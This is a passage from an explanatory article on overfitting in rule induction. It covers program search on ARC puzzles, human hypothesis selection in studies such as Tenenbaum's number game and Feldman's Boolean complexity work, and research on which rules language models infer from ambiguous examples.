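The newer models were tested on the harder puzzles, so the table doesn't show that they overfit more. A weak model may never find a program that fits a hard puzzle's examples, and that puzzle then doesn't count toward its false-positive rate. Counting by puzzle also tends to give a higher rate than counting by program, because an easy puzzle can yield many correct programs but counts only once. The strongest current models probably have lower rates than the two tested on ARC-AGI-2 here.

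A perfect match is still useful evidence. In Nguyen and Trinh's second setting, submitting the output of a program that fit every example ahead of the model's own grid corrected the answers to nine inputs and made no correct answer wrong. Rejecting programs that fail an example also loses few correct ones. In each run over 120 puzzles, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found at most two programs that failed a shown example but got the new input right.

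In the same study, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 93 puzzles when it gave its answers directly as grids, though it had more attempts than when it wrote programs. Of the 28 puzzles that only the direct answers solved, 27 had a program that fitted every example but was wrong. The model could therefore reach the right answer to these puzzles, even though fitting the examples didn't lead it to the right program.

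### Why a longer search can raise the risk

Suppose that on each try a model writes the right program with probability p, and a wrong program that fits the examples with probability q. On average, a share q/(p + q) of the programs that fit the examples will be wrong, however many programs the model writes. But the more programs it writes, the more likely it is that at least one wrong program will fit.

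This matters most on puzzles that are too hard for the model. Say p is zero and q is one in a thousand. After 64 tries, there is a 6% chance that a wrong program has passed every check, and after 2,048 tries the chance is 87%. The longer search will probably end with a wrong rule, whereas the shorter one would probably have ended with no rule, and the user would at least know that something is missing.

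In practice, generating more programs also produces more correct ones. Li and colleagues noted the risk of extra false positives, but the share of puzzles solved rose almost steadily as they drew more samples. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) generated 6,000 candidates per puzzle from each of five models, and half of the candidates were revisions of earlier programs. By pooling the candidates and voting on the output, they solved 52% of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. At least one candidate gave the correct output for 57.25% of the puzzles, so voting failed to select an available correct output on 21 puzzles.

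Stopping at the first program that fits every example is a poor way to avoid wrong rules. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues calculated that it would save 73% of the model calls at their largest budget but solve 56 puzzles instead of 66, because the first program to fit was often wrong and a later one was right.

The source of the candidates matters as well as their number. The same researchers also tried a search that altered and recombined programs at random, without a language model. In three runs over all 120 puzzles, it found no program that fitted the examples. Programs that fit the examples are very rare among all possible programs, and a language model finds them because it mostly writes plausible ones.

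*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes this advantage as a smaller search. Trying every program of length L in an alphabet of |Σ| characters takes up to |Σ|ᴸ attempts, or about 735 billion for six characters of Python. A model that writes a good program with probability p needs about 1/p attempts, or about 100 if one try in a hundred succeeds. In the paper's experiments, a model proposed programs and the researchers kept the one with the fewest errors on held-back examples. This worked with 200 examples on tasks where networks trained in the ordinary way still failed after 100,000 examples.

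The number of programs the model wrote can replace |H| in the bound only if the examples used for the check played no part in writing the programs. With 64 candidates, 68 fresh examples would be enough for the guarantee of 95% confidence and 10% error. The calculation fails for examples the model has already read, because the model may have shaped its programs to fit them.

### Example sets that leave rivals standing

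The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*, using a small programming language for lists with functions such as "first", "last", "maximum", "sort" and "reverse". They generated sets of five examples from known programs, then searched for a different program, as short as the original or shorter, that fitted the same five examples.

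The simplest method worked backwards through each program to find a range of inputs sure to give outputs of a reasonable size, then drew numbers at random from that range. The range could be very narrow. For a program that adds 1 to each number and then computes running products, it was only −4 to 2 for lists of five numbers. With this method, 15% of the example sets were ambiguous, meaning that the search found a rival program that also fit them.

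The best method chose inputs with a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions. Each new input had to affect at least one line of the program differently from the earlier inputs, for example by changing the first number or the maximum where the earlier inputs had not. This method produced ambiguous example sets 4% of the time, compared with 6% for each of two intermediate methods.

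One cause of ambiguity, as in our three lists, was that the maximum was at the same position in every list. Clymo and colleagues found this "relatively common" in sets of only five examples. If each list has three different numbers in random order, it happens on average in one of every 81 sets of five lists. With two numbers per list, it happens in one of every 16 sets.

A preference for short programs would often have favored the wrong one. With the simplest method, 12% of all the sets had a rival strictly shorter than the intended program, so a solver who always chose the shortest program that fit would have been wrong on at least those sets. In 9% of the sets, the rival was the intended program with a part left out, because none of the five examples showed what that part did.

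Someone who knows the intended rule can look for such gaps before using the examples. Nguyen and Trinh did this when they generated training puzzles from a list of known rules. Each puzzle had six pairs of grids. The generator compared the intended rule with up to eight similar rules and with every rule that differed from it in one element, and each of these rivals had to be wrong on at least two of the six pairs. The generator also rejected any puzzle that could be solved by one of 12 shortcuts, such as returning the input unchanged or swapping two colours. For 29% of the 18,635 rules it tried, it didn't produce a puzzle that passed all the checks.

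## How people pick one rule from those that fit

People favor some of the rules that fit over others. If they learn that a computer program accepts the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, they tend to expect it to accept other powers of two and reject even numbers that aren't powers of two, although the rule "even numbers" fits the four examples just as well.

Many psychologists explain such choices with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs based on evidence. For each candidate rule, the solver multiplies the *prior*, the rule's plausibility before any examples, by the *likelihood*, the probability of getting exactly these examples if that rule is the intended one. A rule that fails on any example has a likelihood of zero. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives that rule's *posterior probability*, its plausibility after the examples.

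### The number game

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, tested this account on eight people. He asked them to imagine short programs that accept only some of the numbers up to 100. In each round they saw one or four numbers that a program accepted, supposedly picked at random, and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

If numbers are picked at random from the six that a rule accepts, each has a 1/6 chance on every pick, so the likelihood of getting 16, 8, 2 and 64 in that order is (1/6)⁴. For a rule that accepts 50 numbers, the likelihood is only (1/50)⁴.

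| Rule | Numbers accepted | Likelihood of 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of two (2 to 64) | 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| All numbers up to 100 | 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

The examples therefore favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. If the rule were "even numbers", four random picks would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*. Among the rules that fit, each new example multiplies the advantage of those that accept fewer numbers.

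The prior can delay this result. Suppose a solver starts out thinking that "even numbers" is ten times as plausible as "powers of two". After one example, 16, the likelihoods favour "powers of two" by 8.3 to 1, so "even numbers" is still slightly more plausible. After a second power of two, the likelihoods favour "powers of two" by 69 to 1, which makes it about 7 times as plausible as "even numbers".

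The prior also prevents overfitting. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" accepts only the four numbers shown, so it is just a list of the examples. Its likelihood is five times that of "powers of two", and a solver who went by likelihood alone would always memorise the examples. People avoid this because they find such a rule implausible before they see any examples.

After seeing a single number, such as 16, participants gave most other numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers like 8 and 17. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it was not. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which share no simple mathematical property, their ratings declined gradually with distance and fell below one half about two or three steps beyond the range shown.

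Bayes' rule explains both the gradual decline and the sharp division. "Numbers from 16 to 23" covers eight numbers and "numbers from 15 to 24" ten, so four examples favour the narrower range by only (10/8)⁴, or 2.4 to 1. Many ranges therefore remain plausible, and the expected answer for 25 or 26 is an average over all of them.

To compare the account with the ratings, Tenenbaum built a model with 5,083 rules and tested it against two simpler versions. One ignored size and checked only whether a rule was consistent with the examples. The other always adopted the smallest consistent rule. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match (R²), the full model scored 0.91, the consistency-only version 0.74 and the smallest-rule version 0.47. The consistency-only version worked well for one example but was not confident enough after four. The smallest-rule version worked better after four examples but was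 too confident after one.

The results were similar when people learned a new word. They saw one or three toy animals labeled "blicket" and then picked out other blickets from 24 objects. People took the word to mean dalmatians after seeing three dalmatians, but were unsure after seeing only one. The full model scored 0.98 on this task.

The close match depends partly on how Tenenbaum set the prior probabilities. All but a few dozen of the 5,083 rules in the number game were ranges such as "16 to 23". The model gave the few dozen mathematical rules half of the total prior probability, so before any examples, the average mathematical rule was about 150 times as plausible as the average range. The study therefore supports the model's way of combining priors with evidence, but does less to explain where the priors come from.

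### When the examples don't come from the rule

The size principle holds only if someone drew the examples from the numbers that the rule accepts. Suppose instead that someone draws numbers from 1 to 100 without regard to the rule, and the program then labels each one "yes" or "no". If the draws are 16, 8, 2 and 64, and all four get a "yes", the likelihood is (1/100)⁴ under both "powers of two" and "even numbers". The fact that all four are powers of two is then a coincidence of the draw and is not evidence for either rule. Only a further example, such as 10 with the label "no", can separate them.

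Psychologists call it *strong sampling* when examples are drawn only from those that fit the rule, and *weak sampling* when they are drawn without regard to it. The Gureckis Lab, a psychology research group, has an online version of the number game that lets users switch between the two and watch the probabilities change.

A solver who wrongly assumes strong sampling can become very confident in a rule that is too narrow. This can happen when a setter picks a neatly patterned example of a broad rule. In the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 experiment, for instance, the intended rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

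Our three lists don't meet the condition either, because "take the largest" determines the output for a list but not which lists the setter writes. "Take the first" and "take the largest" therefore have equal likelihoods, and the solver's choice between them depends entirely on the prior.

### A preference for short rules

Simplicity is one plausible source of the prior. In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a study of how hard people find different rules for sorting objects. The eight objects varied in three features with two values each, and every rule accepted four of them. There are 70 such rules, but only six types if we ignore which feature plays which part.

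The filing clerk's folders can illustrate all six types if we consider only whether a folder is urgent, paid or foreign. People found type I easiest, then type II. Types III, IV and V were harder, and about equally so, and type VI was the hardest.

| Type | What goes in the top drawer | Feldman's length | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Urgent folders | 1 | 1 |
| II | Folders that are both urgent and paid, or neither | 4 | 4 |
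| III | Foreign folders if urgent, domestic folders if paid | 6 | 4 |
| IV | Folders with at least two of the three features | 6 | 5 |
| V | Urgent folders, but the reverse for those both paid and foreign | 6 | 6 |
| VI | Folders with an odd number of the three features | 10 | 10 |

Feldman proposed an explanation for this order in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). A rule's *Boolean complexity* is the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest formula for it that uses only "and", "or" and "not". The formula for Type II, for example, is "urgent and paid, or not urgent and not paid", which has four mentions. The complexities Feldman gives for the types rise in exactly the order of difficulty.

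That match is slightly overstated, because two of Feldman's formulas can be shortened. Finding the shortest formula is very hard in general, so he used approximate methods. Type III needs only four mentions, as in "foreign and urgent, or domestic and paid", so it ties with type II, which people found easier. The easiest and hardest types still have the shortest and longest formulas.

A rule's length also depends on the language it is written in, as it did for Python and SQL. If we allow the connective "either but not both", type VI needs only three mentions, and the hardest rule becomes one of the shortest. People's difficulty with type VI suggests that they don't normally think in a language with that connective, or at least don't find it easy to use.

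Feldman then tested many more rules on a total of 215 people. They had to recognise species of imaginary amoebas that differed in the number, size, shape and shading of their nuclei. There were 41 types of rule, with three or four features and two to four amoebas in the smaller group. Participants saw every amoeba, sorted into examples and non-examples, for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified them all from memory.

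People made more mistakes as the formulas got longer, and fewer when the smaller group was labelled "examples". Together, length and labelling explained about half of the variation in performance. In the commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but noted that it came from a restricted domain.

*Simplicity and complexity of probabilistically defined concepts* (*Psychological Review*, 2026) reports later experiments that widen that domain to continuous features and probabilistic categories. People learned a category more easily when fewer features were enough to roughly recover it than when they had to combine features.

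People may find short rules easier to learn without preferring them. Feldman's participants saw every possible amoeba, so the examples left no doubt about the correct category, and the experiment measured how well people learned and remembered it. Zhang (2025) provides more direct evidence of a preference. In a sorting task, people and neural networks both learned simple rules before mastering a more complex one, and the people kept relying on the simple rules. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, a review of this research, suggests that people may adopt the simplest category consistent with the examples.

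### Between too simple and too complex

A solver that favors simple rules too strongly can miss a complicated pattern. *Conceptual complexity and the bias/variance tradeoff* (Briscoe and Feldman, 2011) places people between oversimplifying and overfitting. An earlier conference paper, *Conceptual Complexity and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Briscoe and Feldman, 2006), describes an experiment in which 13 students learned to tell pirate ships from friendly ones by their flags.

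Each flag had a black rectangle and a sword. The rectangle's width and the sword's angle varied, so each flag can be plotted as a point on a chart of width against angle. The pirate flags formed between one and five clusters on this chart. Students classified 150 ships for each number of clusters and learned after each ship whether they were right. They got about 80% right with two clusters but were close to guessing with four or five.

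The researchers compared the students with two models of learning. A *prototype model* averages all the pirate flags it has processed and classifies a new flag by its similarity to that average. An *exemplar model* stores every flag and compares the new one with all of them. The prototype model can represent only one cluster, so the students did better than it did when there were two or three. The exemplar model can fit almost any arrangement, and it did better than the students when there were four or five clusters, because they could not keep track of that much detail.

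The students were therefore more flexible than one model and less flexible than the other. Briscoe and Feldman point out that the best level of flexibility depends on how complicated the categories are, which a learner can't know in advance. The two kinds of ship had somewhat overlapping flags, so the overfitting here is closer to the textbook kind.

### Considering only a few rules

In Tenenbaum's model, the solver weighs thousands of rules at once. People almost certainly don't do this. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes evidence that an individual often uses only one or two rules.

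In a classic experiment, more than 100 people learned two categories and then sorted seven new objects. A reanalysis found that, for each object, the share of people who chose one category was very close to the Bayesian prediction. But hardly anyone's full set of seven answers looked like an average over many rules. Each person seemed to have picked one or a few rules and applied them throughout, with more people picking the more probable rules.

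Each person's full set of answers is informative because group totals can hide which rule each person uses. Suppose half of a group uses "take the first" and half uses "take the largest". On [2, 6, 4], half will answer 2 and half 6. On [3, 5, 8], half will answer 3 and half 8. The group looks undecided between the two rules, but the people who answered 2 will also answer 3, and each person may have had no doubt about their rule.

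*Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) examines how people come up with the few rules they consider. Its example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who spent years trying to reconcile planetary observations with circular orbits. He considered several other shapes before trying ellipses, so the trouble was that ellipses had not come to mind, rather than that he preferred circles to them.

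Dasgupta and colleagues propose that people search roughly as follows:

1. Start with one hypothesis, often one that the question suggests.
2. Think of a small change to it.
3. If the changed hypothesis is more probable, given the evidence and the prior, switch to it.
4. If it is less probable, switch only sometimes. A hypothesis half as probable gets accepted half the time.
5. Repeat from step 2 until time or patience runs out.

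A computer that ran this procedure for long enough would visit each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. People stop early, so their conclusions stay close to the starting point.

Such a search could easily get stuck on our lists. A solver who starts with "take the first" might try "take the second" or "take the last", find that each fails on the examples, and return to "take the first". "Take the largest" fits every example, but a solver would have to abandon position altogether to find it, which isn't a small change.

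The proposal accounts for several known biases in people's judgments of probability. One is *anchoring*, in which an early suggestion pulls later answers towards it. Another is that people judge a possibility more likely when the question lists typical examples of it, and less likely when the question lists unusual ones. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both the increase and the decrease in one type of experiment. They only partly confirmed their predictions about time pressure and mental load. They also note that people often come close to the Bayesian ideal when an experimenter supplies all the hypotheses, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in thinking of the hypotheses.

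These experiments are mostly about how people judge probabilities. The same procedure may describe how people look for rules, but the evidence for that is less direct.

### Why a short search can be sensible, and what it costs

Vul and colleagues argue that considering very few possibilities can be the best use of limited time. For example, someone might have to choose between two options, where the better one has probability p of being right. If they weigh all the evidence, they always pick the better option and are right with probability p. If they instead think of just one possibility, drawn in proportion to its probability, they pick the better option with probability p and the worse one with probability 1 − p, so they are right with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.7, this is 58%, compared with 70% for weighing all the evidence.

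If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, the full calculation is right 75% of the time on average over many choices, using one possibility is right 67% of the time, and guessing blindly is right 50% of the time. Using one possibility therefore achieves two thirds of the full calculation's improvement over guessing.

Thinking also takes time. Suppose it takes ten seconds to act on each choice and one second to consider each possibility, and that wrong choices cost nothing:

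| Possibilities considered | Average accuracy | Choices per hour | Right choices per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 360 | 180 |
| 1 | 67% | 327 | 218 |
| 3 | 70% | 277 | 194 |
| 5 | 71% | 240 | 171 |

Considering only one possibility can give the most right choices in a given time, but considering more is worthwhile when thinking is quicker relative to acting, or when errors do more harm. People seem to adjust to this. Vul and colleagues estimated how many possibilities people considered in 25 studies where they predicted which of two options would pay off. The number tended to be higher when people had more to gain from choosing well (a correlation of 0.61).

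The argument works less well for a rule that someone will use repeatedly. Each choice in the table is a new one, so the mistakes are scattered among many successes. But a clerk who applies the wrong filing rule to a thousand folders repeats the same mistake every time the rule gives the wrong drawer. Thinking for a few more minutes at the start would add very little time per folder.

People who stop searching early can also miss that other rules fit. Someone who thinks only of "take the first" sees that it fits all three lists and has no particular reason to doubt it. If they had also thought of "take the largest", they would know that both rules fit and could ask for another list to tell them apart.

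### Wrong answers that people share

If people start from similar priors and stop after a few candidates, they should often make the same mistakes. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) found that people did so on ARC puzzles. They gave CogARC, their collection of 75 puzzles from the original ARC training set, to 40 people under supervision and then to 220 people online, and recorded every change each person made to the answer grid.

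Participants had up to three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was correct. The supervised group solved 89.5% of the puzzles on average, and the online group solved 80.1%. In the online group, the share of people who solved a puzzle on the first attempt ranged from 12% to 98% depending on the puzzle, with a median of 74%.

Many people submitted the same wrong answers, although a coloured grid can be filled in wrongly in an enormous number of ways. One puzzle required adding a red segment to complete a rotating pattern. On the first attempt, 54 people in the online group got it right, while 71 gave one of three common wrong answers. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to turn green every connected group of fewer than three same-coloured tiles, and two wrong answers came up repeatedly.

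Random slips would rarely produce the same grid many times. The recordings also suggest that people were carrying out a definite plan. In the puzzle about small groups of tiles, people who gave a common wrong answer mostly drew it with about as few unnecessary steps as those who got the puzzle right. Across all 75 puzzles, how directly people drew their answers was unrelated to the puzzle's difficulty. But people spent longer looking at the harder puzzles before they started drawing, and independent raters had judged the rules of those puzzles to be more complex, so the difficulty seems to lie mainly in finding the rule.

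Ahn and colleagues trace the shared errors to plausible but wrong ideas about how the grids should change. Some of these ideas did not strictly fit the examples, so they are not overfitting in the sense used here. Checking them against the pairs on the screen would have exposed the mistake. Ahn's team had to infer the rules from the grids people drew. Other researchers got a clearer picture by asking for the rules in words, using a related set of puzzles called ConceptARC.

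Learning that an answer was wrong helped some people. In the online group, a second attempt raised the share of puzzles solved by about 13 percentage points, and a third raised it by only another 4. Practice did not make people better at finding rules. Over the session they began drawing sooner and became slightly less accurate, perhaps because they were getting tired.

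## How language models pick one rule from those that fit

To find out which rule a language model has picked, researchers give it examples that fit two rules equally well, then a case where the rules give different answers. For the list [2, 6, 4], "take the first" gives 2 and "take the largest" gives 6. A single answer could be a mistake, so a proper test uses many such cases and measures how often the answers follow each rule.

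In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-3. In one version, the model read 16 labelled reviews. Eight were favourable film reviews labelled 1, and eight were unfavourable restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the label could stand for the reviewer's opinion or for the subject. The model then had to label reviews such as a favourable one of a restaurant, which would be 1 if the label stood for opinion and 0 if it stood for subject. Across 1,200 test cases, a model with no preference would follow each feature about half the time.

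The researchers compared a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained only to continue text with a version also trained to follow instructions. Both strongly favoured the opinion in a review over its subject, its length and whether it contained the word "food". With a set of online comments, neither had a clear preference between toxicity and features such as which gender a comment mentioned.

The two versions differed when the examples were pairs of sentences and the label could mean that the first sentence implied the second. The instruction-trained version tended to follow implication, while the plain version tended to follow superficial features, such as whether the sentences shared the same words. Both were given the same kind of examples, so the difference came from their training, which works here like a prior.

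### What instructions could change

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the feature they used less often. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", stated the rule in an instruction, or added a one-line explanation to every example. They also tried replacing half of the examples with ones that fitted only this intended feature. The table shows how often the instruction-trained version followed the intended feature, rather than implication, on the sentence pairs.

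| Help given | Government text or fiction | Negation in the second sentence | Relative length | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% | 27% | 39% |
| Meaningful labels | 96% | 34% | 23% | 36% |
| Instruction | 71% | 63% | 34% | 35% |
| Explanations | 76% | 44% | 54% | 42% |
| Examples that rule out implication | 66% | 35% | 40% | 52% |

Meaningful labels almost entirely determined which rule the model followed when the feature was the type of text, but they had no effect when it was word overlap. The strangest result is in the bottom row. Half of those examples contradicted implication, which should have ruled it out, but the model still followed it on between a third and two thirds of the test cases.

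GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer models follow instructions much better. But a programmer who pastes lists into a chatbot can still use the easiest of these remedies, a meaningful label. Naming the output column "maximum" favours the rule "take the largest" and requires no further examples.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A test with two features can detect only rules that the researchers thought of in advance. Asking the model to state its rule can reveal others. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, an ARC-format collection designed to be easy for people. It has 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

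The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. These are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Each model read the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour, and returned an output grid and a rule in words. For comparison, they used answers and rules from an earlier study in which people saw the grids as pictures. Models and people each had one attempt.

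The team graded the rules by hand. An *intended* rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule worked on the shown examples but relied on something else, and an *incorrect* rule failed on the shown examples. One person graded each rule and another reviewed the grade. When four graders independently graded a sample of 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

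| Solver | Puzzles with a correct grid | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct grids. Although o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

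In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, "then by their color value in ascending order as a tie-breaker", and remove the first two. The "color value" is the arbitrary digit that stands for each colour. Gemini's rule happened to remove the right shapes in the examples but removed the wrong ones in the new grid, so Gemini had overfitted.

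In another puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was instead to find the digits that appeared least often and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and, by luck, also gave the correct output for the new grid.

In a third puzzle, the solver had to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest box around them. This rule would have given the right answer for the puzzle's other test grids too, so even testing it on several held-out cases would not have revealed the error.

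The percentages also show how often a single held-out grid exposed an unintended rule:

| Model | Unintended rules | Correct grid anyway | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 137 | 76 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 105 | 57 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 | 25 | 45 |

For o3 and Gemini, more than half of the unintended rules passed. Some of these may be harmless. One of Gemini's rules determined whether a cell was inside a shape by checking whether empty cells connected it to the edge of the grid. The graders called this unintended, but such a rule may give the same output as the intended one on nearly every grid.

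The models didn't always give the same kind of rule for a puzzle. When each model tried 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule got the same grade all three times for only about 55% of them. Over four runs with different settings, o3 stated an intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 puzzles. In the run shown in the tables, it did so for about 275, so for many puzzles it could produce the intended rule but gave a different one.

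### How far the comparison with people holds

People saw the grids as pictures, so they could not have sorted shapes by colour code. Beger and colleagues accept that people who read the grids as digits might take some of the same shortcuts, though nobody had tested this. They object to treating a high score on digit grids as proof that a model uses the concepts the puzzles are supposed to measure.

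The human data are also incomplete. The earlier study collected no rules for wrong answers, and Beger's team could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, people's share of such rules would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, because 91% of the human rules the team could classify were intended.

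In a smaller test, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 77% and 81% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. A solver that used only shapes and positions should do equally well with either. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format rather than from rules based on numbers, since models have probably seen many ARC puzzles written with digits.

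The newest models' near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 leave open how many of their correct grids come from unintended rules.

### Whether models prefer the simplest explanation

Some of the unintended rules were much more complicated than the intended ones, which suggests that models don't always choose the simplest rule that fits. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested this with a benchmark, INABHYD. In each problem, the model reads a description of a small world of categories with one or more facts missing, then has to propose hypotheses that explain a set of observations.

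Suppose we know that rats and squirrels are rodents, and we observe that two rats and a squirrel are mammals. "All rodents are mammals" explains all three observations. "All rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together also explain them, but that takes two hypotheses, and neither covers a mouse. The real problems use invented categories such as "wumpus", so that facts about animals can't help the models.

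The benchmark gives each explanation a quality score. An explanation that leaves out an observation scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the average number of times each of its hypotheses is needed, divided by the same average for the simplest explanation. Here the simplest explanation is the single hypothesis about rodents, which is needed three times, so its average is 3. The other explanation has two hypotheses, needed three times in total, so its average is 1.5 and its score is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

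When one fact was missing and the categories had one level, all seven models found the simplest explanation more than 80% of the time. Problems with several missing facts were much harder. Adding a second level of categories cut most models' accuracy from above 80% to below 50%, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, every model explained all the observations in at least a fifth of the problems, but very rarely in the simplest way.

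Although OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Meta's older Llama 3 70B, they often gave explanations that worked but were needlessly long. A common fault was repeating an observation as a hypothesis. Such a hypothesis always fits, but it is useless for new cases, like a program that stores the three lists shown.

### When the examples leave no doubt

A model might choose an unintended rule only because that rule also fits the examples. In *InductionBench*, Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) ruled out this explanation by giving models enough examples to identify the intended rule with certainty.

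In these tasks, rules change strings of letters. For example, a rule might turn b into a whenever the b comes straight after "ba". If the solver knows that the only letters are a and b, and that each change depends on at most the two letters before it, then seeing what happens to the 15 strings of up to three letters (counting the empty string) is enough to identify the rule. Only "bab" changes, becoming "baa". These 15 strings are a characteristic sample, like the clerk's four well-chosen folders.

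A harder version used four letters, each change could depend on three neighbouring letters, and the model had to find three rules. It saw twice as many examples as it needed. OpenAI's o3-mini found about two thirds of the correct rules over 30 problems, but its full set of rules reproduced every example in only five problems. The other five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, did so in none.

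These failures are not overfitting, since a short program could have caught them by running the rules on the strings in the prompt. The share of problems with a perfect fit fell steeply as Hua and colleagues added correct examples, even though these should only have helped. Perhaps the models lost track of details in the longer prompts.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

The two best models on those string problems, o3-mini and o1-mini, were both reasoning models. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found the opposite with games. They wrote hidden rules for versions of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game, showed models short records of play, and asked them to state the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others were special, such as one that let a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one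 square diagonally.

Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, and the reasoning models scored below 25%. The gaps were similar in the other games. The most common mistake the reasoning models made in their working was to use arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating card suits as numbers. This accounted for 40% to 61% of failures, depending on the game and model. Gemini made much the same mistake when it sorted shapes by colour code.

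Other studies found a clear advantage for reasoning models:

| Study | Task | Reasoning models | Other models | Result for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Hidden game rules | o3, DeepSeek-R1 (32B), QwQ-32B, Grok-3-Mini | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max, Grok-2 | Worse on special rules |
| Hua and colleagues | Changes to strings | o3-mini, o1-mini | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, two Llama models | Better |
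| Beger and colleagues | ConceptARC, as digits | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60–77% of grids correct, against 7–15% |
| Sun and Saparov | Invented categories | GPT-5.4, o3 | Llama 3 70B | Better |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways. In the games, three of the four reasoning models were small, and they were compared with models that included the much larger DeepSeek-V3. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the full-sized o3 also did badly. In the study of invented categories, GPT-5.4 and o3 may have outperformed Llama 3 70B largely because they are newer and stronger.

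The scoring also differed. In the games, GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the hidden one, so a rule that fitted every recorded move could still be marked wrong. Some of its judgments were questionable. In one blackjack example, the hidden rule was that a pair of different suits loses, and GPT-4o rejected the answer that any pair loses. With a single pack of cards, those are the same rule, because two cards of equal rank always differ in suit.

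Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation in which each step of reasoning corrects part of the remaining error but adds noise. They conclude that error first falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer. The rise happens only if later steps are noisier, less relevant or more heavily weighted than earlier ones. If every step has the same effect, for example halving the error and adding 1, an error of 10 goes to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and keeps falling towards 2.

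Their remedies suggest a narrower conclusion, that the trouble lies in how the models reasoned, because more orderly reasoning helped. They gave the reasoning models a template (list the pieces or cards, propose rules, check them), worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With all three, the reasoning models overtook the others in most of the games.

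The ConceptARC grades offer a cleaner comparison, because Beger and colleagues ran o3 at two levels of reasoning effort on the same puzzles. Without tools, the grades for its rules work out as follows:

| o3's rules on 480 puzzles | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 257 | 262 |
| Unintended | 99 | 136 |
| Incorrect | 118 | 81 |
| Unclear or missing | 6 | 1 |
| Correct grids | 328 | 370 |

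With more reasoning, o3 stated 37 fewer rules that failed on the examples and 37 more that fitted them in an unintended way. The number of intended rules hardly changed. There was only one run at each reasoning level, so small differences mean little. But the pattern would explain how reasoning can raise a score without bringing a model much closer to the rule the setter meant, since reasoning helps the model find a rule that fits the examples, and several rules do.

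### When seeing more favours the wrong rule

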